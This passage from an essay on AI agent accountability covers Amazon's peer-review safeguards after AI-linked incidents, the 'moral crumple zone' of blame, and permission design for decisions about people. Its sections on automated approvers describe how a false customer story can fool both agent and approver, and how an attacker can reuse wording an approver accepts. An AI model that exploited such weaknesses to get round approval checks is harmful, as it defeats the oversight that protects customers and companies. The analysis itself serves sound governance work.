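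Amazon responded by adding safeguards, including "mandatory peer review for production access". A second person now has to review an engineer's access to live systems. This falls between approving single actions and setting limits, because a person reviews the access but not necessarily each action. As with a standing approval, its safety depends on which actions it allows.

Amazon later introduced extra reviews by senior engineers for AI-assisted changes, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. The paper describes internal documents that had linked a "trend of incidents", with consequences including lost orders, to changes made with the help of generative AI. Amazon replied that only one incident directly involved AI tools, and that it happened because an engineer followed inaccurate advice an agent had drawn from an outdated internal wiki.

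Narrow permissions for the agent wouldn't have prevented the wiki incident, because a person made the change. A senior engineer who knew the wiki was out of date might have caught the problem, but one who relied on the same wiki might not. The extra reviews also need experienced people with time to spare. In the Financial Times follow-up, *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, engineers say job cuts have left their units with more urgent incidents each day. None of these accounts compares incident numbers from before and after the new reviews, so it isn't clear whether the reviews worked.

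### Blame without control

Naming one person as responsible for an agent can be unfair if that person couldn't have prevented the harm. In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and an employee can similarly absorb blame and protect the company that built or chose the system. SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) applies the idea to AI agents and warns that the named owner may have signed off on a system they didn't design, can't fully inspect and have little power to stop.

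In an IBM (2026) survey of 2,000 technology executives, two-thirds of chief information and technology officers said they are held accountable for AI systems they don't fully control. IBM sells products for controlling AI, so it has an interest in this finding. Still, an ordinary employee who deploys an agent presumably has less control than these executives do.

Responsibility is also hard to assign when many people contribute to one failure. AIhub, a website about AI research, describes cases in which no single person or company controls every step. For example, a customer might invent a damage report, a model from an outside company might treat it as genuine, and a manager might have set the refund limit too high. Under Brandwine's rule, the employee who deployed the agent would answer for all of this.

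Defenders of end-to-end accountability can reply that approval steps create the same unfairness. A reviewer who has three minutes for each case and approves a bad refund has also signed off on a mistake they had little chance of catching. Some experts have a related worry about calling agents autonomous. In September 2026, 72% of an AI expert panel run by *MIT Sloan Management Review* and Boston Consulting Group agreed that governance that treats agents as autonomous decision makers will fail. One panelist, Amit Shah, said that calling agents autonomous allows "blame laundering with better vocabulary", because a machine can't bear moral responsibility. SmarterArticles accepts his point but argues that naming a single owner can shift blame just as easily.

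A company can reduce the unfairness by matching responsibility to control. Whoever sets the refund limit should answer for it, and whoever deploys the agent should be able to see its permissions, narrow them and switch it off without approval. The company would need to record every change to an agent's permissions, including who made it and why. In the December case, Amazon would mainly need to know who gave the engineer's role such broad access. In its published reply, Amazon blames a misconfigured role but doesn't say who configured it, so "user error" could refer to a mistake by someone other than the engineer using Kiro.

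### Errors by automated approvers

Replacing a tired reviewer with an AI model introduces different kinds of errors. *AI Oversight, Liability Laundering, and the Risk Managers*, a post on the European Commission's Futurium platform, argues that companies sell automated oversight built on the same unstable models it is supposed to check. According to the post, this oversight produces reports that show no problems, which then help justify deploying more agents.

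The objection is strongest when the agent and the approver make the same mistakes. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 refunds, 90 of them wrong, and the approver catches 89% of the wrong ones, the rate at which Anthropic's classifier blocked dangerous commands. About 10 wrong refunds get through. Now suppose 45 of the 90 rely on a false story that fools both the agent and the approver. The approver catches none of those and 89% of the other 45, so about 50 get through. A second approver based on the same model might add very little.

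Supporters of automation can answer that people miss errors too, often many more of them, and that a company can choose an automated approver less likely to share the agent's mistakes. The company could give the approver the order and payment records but not the customer's message, so the message couldn't influence its decision. Fixed rules don't use a language model, so a customer's persuasion can't change the result.

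Automated approvers are also much easier to test. A company might hesitate to plant 5,000 false refund requests in its employees' work, but it could run them through an automated approver overnight and repeat the test whenever the model changed. The results would apply only to errors like the planted ones. An attacker who found wording that the approver accepted could reuse it until someone noticed, so the payment limits would still be necessary.

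### Judgments about people

Limits help least when the hard part is deciding what is fair. A company can cap the size of a refund, but no cap determines whether a family should lose its benefits or which applicant deserves a job. An agent can get either decision wrong while staying within its permissions. Holding someone accountable afterwards is also a weak remedy, because a rejected applicant may never learn that the agent made a mistake, and a family may fall behind on rent before anyone corrects one.

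Brandwine's position allows human approval in these cases, since he accepts it where a company absolutely needs it. Companies can identify such cases in advance. Markovic describes a classification tree that Bradesco, a Brazilian bank, uses to sort AI projects by whether they use personal data, whether they run live or in batches, and whether a person must stay in the loop. Each combination determines a risk level and a set of controls.

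In the European Commission's hiring and lending experiment, professionals were as likely to follow a discriminatory model as a fair one, even after a warning. This is a reason not to ask a person to approve an AI's recommendation as a formality, but it doesn't show that the AI should decide alone. The person could instead make the decision, while the agent collects the records and checks that none is missing.

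Permissions can enforce this division of work. An AI benefits agent might be allowed to read a family's file and draft a letter, while only a caseworker's account can end the payments. The agent then can't end them itself, however confident it is or however long the caseworker takes to answer. The caseworker still needs enough time to read the file, and the agency has to make sure nobody lets the agent use the caseworker's account.
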